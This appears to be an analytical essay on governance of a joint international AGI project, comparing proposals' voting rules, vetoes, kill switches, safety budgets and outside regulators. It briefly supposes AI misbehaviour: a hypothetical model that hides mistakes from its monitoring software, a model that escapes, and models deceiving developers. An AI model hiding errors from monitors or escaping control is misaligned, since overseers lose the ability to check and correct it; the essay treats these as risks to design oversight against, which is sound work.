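*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a more detailed plan from the research organisation Forethought, names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own shares in the project, hire one or more existing labs to do the work, and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. Other countries that stopped such training would receive cheap access to the models and some of the shares. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes further and would allow advanced AI development at only one facility in the world.

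The European plans do not require any American lab to stop. In *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations asks for €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion for data centres. That would leave €5–10 billion for everything else, including salaries and safety research. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a similar partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and equipment but too little to reach the frontier alone.

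Either project might struggle to catch up. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the other G7 countries together had about 7 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025. They argue that better methods could make up for some of the gap, and add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Hiring them could be difficult, however. CFG notes that EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, added only 21 people in 2023, for a total of 36, and partly blames unclear governance for its hiring trouble.

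A European lab that trailed the leaders would give them little reason to slow down. It could still improve safety by publishing research that the leaders use, and the first of CFG's four areas is research into how models work and how to make them reliable. But CFG's plan also promises to strengthen Europe's economy "from day one", which would give the governments paying for it a reason to push for products.

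### Who could stop a model

| Project | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets information | Who can stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Companies and governments, with money, staff and computing power | Left open | Outside scientists can study the models; separate teams may keep some training methods to themselves | Left open, within agreed limits on risk |
| CFG's European project | The EU, member countries and some companies | A board of member countries, by supermajority on strategy; companies only advise | Open by default; only full members see sensitive work | Managers applying a safety framework that the board approves |
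| Bridge powers' partnership | Members, in money or in kind | Left to the founders | Members share findings regularly and protect joint secrets | Left to the founders |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments, companies and investors | The US government, after consulting the others | Members learn of planned training runs; access depends on contribution | The US government; others can object or leave |
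| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The US, with 52 percent of votes, on most matters | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model | The US or any four founders can block a release |

The last entry follows from Forethought's rule that major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Releasing a model counts as a major decision, but Forethought's examples don't include starting a training run, so the United States might be able to start one without any other country's vote. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought includes these to keep the United States from seizing the project, but they could also help stop a model that escaped.

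Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which this plan is based, had a subtler rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed another 12.5 percentage points for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. European members could therefore delay a launch for two months, but could not stop it if those three countries sided with the Americans. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously, and Intelsat reached global coverage within five years. This record shows that such voting rules can work quickly, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle danger, because Intelsat's satellites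 were not dangerous.

In Belfield's partnership, an ally that disliked a training run could withdraw. The threat of withdrawal would be strongest at the beginning, when the project still needed the ally's money. Once the ally had helped pay for data centres in the United States, it would lose its investment by leaving, and the data centres would keep running. The partnership would be safer alongside two other institutions Belfield describes, a national regulator that approves large training runs in advance and an international agency that could oversee the partnership.

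*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a simpler rule that would let the project pause whenever any participating country had serious concerns about its next phase. This rule makes stopping easy, but a general veto can make it harder. For example, under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a council initially made up of the United States and China would adopt the budget and approve special inspections. The council could take new action only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by its technical body. Either country could therefore block an inspection or a budget increase that the other thought necessary.

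A joint project could also begin with one lab giving up its own project to help another's. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it didn't specify how much money or computing power OpenAI would contribute. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, but it may think that no rival meets the conditions.

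### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against merging the Western labs but stresses that this conclusion is uncertain.

A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but the reduction might be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other and because regulation could restrain separate labs. A merger would also end some useful rivalry. Competing labs have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025.

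A joint project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If American labs pooled their computing power, they might get far enough ahead to pause for several months when it mattered most. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might waste the advantage. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

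Whether a single project would be more secure is also uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. Forethought thinks governments could protect several labs well enough by helping them or requiring strict security.

Concentration of power is the deciding factor in the paper's assessment. A single project would control the strongest models and work closely with one government. Without rival labs, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if somebody had secretly trained a model to obey a small group. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they were powerful enough. Competing companies sell access to their best models because they need the income, but a monopoly would do so only as long as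 its policy required it.

Brundage replies that people can centralise the machines without centralising control over them. At CERN, for example, many governments control a single laboratory. Forethought's later plan for an international project is meant to share control in a similar way, with split models and kill switches. Its author tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option. The two Forethought papers conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one mainly addresses the risks of a project tied to the US government alone.

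The argument against merging depends heavily on regulation. In 2024, Forethought assumed that governments could feasibly curb the worst effects of racing between Western labs, but acknowledged it might be wrong about this. Two years later, the White House Accord sets no limit on speed, and the Trump administration has opposed a law that would. The authors also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader who thinks the danger is greater, or regulation less likely, has more reason to favour a merger.

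### A regulator or a laboratory

Some critics think any joint laboratory would solve the wrong problem. In their view, safety suffers mainly because nobody can make companies follow rules, and another laboratory would not change that. They add that the version governments might fund, a European lab trying to catch up, would do little for safety, while merging all the leading labs and pausing would do a lot but has hardly any chance of happening. They prefer a treaty that forbids the most dangerous practices, followed by an international inspectorate.

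Chatham House also warns that laboratories that study safety without building the strongest models would depend on companies for access to those models and would learn of new dangers late. Such laboratories might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where researchers can see problems as they arise.

The reply is that inspectors need reliable tests, and nobody yet has one for whether a model is deceiving its developers. A law requiring labs to pass such a test would not create it. Chatham House notes that private companies may spend too little on tools that everyone could use, such as auditing methods and common tests, and that a publicly funded laboratory could supply them as a complement to regulation. Brundage adds that the best security engineers and safety researchers are spread across competing organisations, so each can help only one.

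This reply supports a joint safety laboratory better than a joint frontier project. A joint laboratory could develop tests for a regulator without requiring firms to merge their models. A merged project would still need a regulator, as ITER did despite having no competitors. It would need one even more than separate labs do, because customers and rivals could no longer punish it for carelessness.

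### A three-month delay in a project of three labs

A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rule matters. Labs A, B and C own equal shares of a joint project, and lab D has stayed out. Shortly before release, the project's testers find that its new model sometimes hides mistakes from the software monitoring it. They ask for three months to find the cause and fix it.

The delay would cost each member $500 million: $250 million in postponed profit, $150 million from customers who would move to D, and $100 million for the safety work. A serious accident would cost each member $12 billion, so cutting the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $120 million to each. A expects the delay to cut the chance by 1 point, B by 5, and C by 8.

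The table shows each member's expected gain or loss from the delay. In the second row, D responds to the delay by cutting its own testing to release sooner. This adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone just as much. In the third row, a law makes D wait too, so no customers move to D.

| What D does | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plans | −$380 million | +$100 million | +$460 million | For the delay |
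| Cuts its testing | −$620 million | −$140 million | +$220 million | Against |
| Has to wait too | −$230 million | +$250 million | +$610 million | For the delay |

If the delay needs everyone's consent, A blocks it. If D keeps to its plans, B and C could offer A money to agree. A would want at least $380 million, and B and C could pay up to $560 million between them and still gain. But A would have a reason to exaggerate its losses, and the release date might arrive before they agreed on a price.

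If the release needs everyone's consent instead, C can stop it alone. But if the $300 million for safety work also needs a unanimous vote, A can block that work by refusing to pay. The model then sits unused for three months, each member loses $400 million, and the model is no safer because nobody has found the fault.

Under majority vote, B and C outvote A as long as D keeps to its plans, and A must pay its $500 million. If A has kept its own laboratory and a copy of the model, it now has a strong reason to defect by releasing the model itself. It would avoid the cost of the delay and could take customers from B and C, and it would expect to lose only $120 million from the added risk. B and C would then be in much the same position as when D cuts its testing, and B might change its vote.

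The result also depends on the project's voting rules. If A held 52 percent of the votes, as the United States would in Forethought's plan, A alone could defeat the delay under a simple majority. Under that plan's stricter rule for releases, A would need support from other members to release the model.

**A central director and an outside safety authority.** The members have paid for safety work at the start of the year, and the director can begin the same day without asking them. The authority decides whether the project may release the model, and it also counts the harm to people outside the project, which in this example would be $200 billion. Even if A is right that the delay cuts the risk by only 1 point, the delay prevents about $2.4 billion in expected harm and costs the members $1.5 billion. The authority would therefore order the delay, whereas three members who all shared A's view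 would have unanimously agreed to release the model.

An authority that loses nothing from a delay can also be too cautious, for instance by holding back a model long after the fault is fixed. Publishing in advance what the project must show would limit this. The authority may also have no power over D, which is a bigger weakness. If A's estimate is right and D cuts its testing, the delay makes an accident more likely overall.

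D does well under every rule unless the law covers D. It gains customers worth $450 million from the delay and pays nothing for the safety work. If the project publishes what it learns, D can also fix the same fault in its own model for free. The project should probably publish anyway, since an accident at D would hurt the project's members too.

### What safety investment would depend on

Several design choices would affect whether a joint project spent more on safety than separate labs, and there is better evidence about some of them than others.

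A budget that the project could spend only on safety would have solved the problem of A refusing to pay. The case for such a budget rests mostly on reasoning. OpenAI, which had no such protection in place, promised its safety team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team reportedly never received the full amount. DARPA got Sematech to reserve a fifth of its budget for outside projects, so a funder can at least secure such a commitment. In a project like Brundage's, the safety budget would have to stay protected while computing power moves to capability research.

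Members should be able to use a veto to delay a release, but not to delay funding for testing whether it is safe. The contrast between ITER's budget vetoes and its regulator's safety veto offers some evidence for this rule, but no consortium has tried it on AI. Brundage warns that a member with a secret project could vote for delay to gain time to catch up. A time limit on delays, like Intelsat's, would reduce that danger, especially if an outside authority had to approve any extension.

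A joint project should be able to make an emergency stop without waiting for its members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger a pause, and that warnings travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies use for urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

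More evidence supports the preference for cash dues, though it concerns speed and waste more than safety. ITER lost years partly because its members supplied parts, and Airbus's partners could hide what their work cost. Lending staff has worked better at Sematech and the nuclear industry's INPO. A joint AI project could therefore accept researchers from its members but should ask for money instead of separately built training or monitoring systems. Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute computing power, data and staff as well as money, which may make it easier to recruit members but harder to tell who has contributed a fair share.

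Covering rivals matters most in the economic models and in the example, where D's behaviour alone reversed the vote. The historical cases provide little evidence about this. The best real-world evidence that it matters is that several labs' safety rules allow them to weaken safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. A law could cover rivals without a merger, and Belfield suggests enforcing such a law by refusing advanced chips to companies that don't comply.

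Industries have tried outside inspection more than any of the other measures, with mixed results. It made ITER do more safety work but had no measurable effect at chemical companies, whose auditors checked only management systems. Inspectors of a joint AI project would therefore need to test the models directly and be able to stop a training run. That access would increase the risk of theft, so they would have to work inside the project's secure data centres. They should also answer to someone other than the project's members. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who estimate the project's risks from those who manage them, but both groups would still work for the project.
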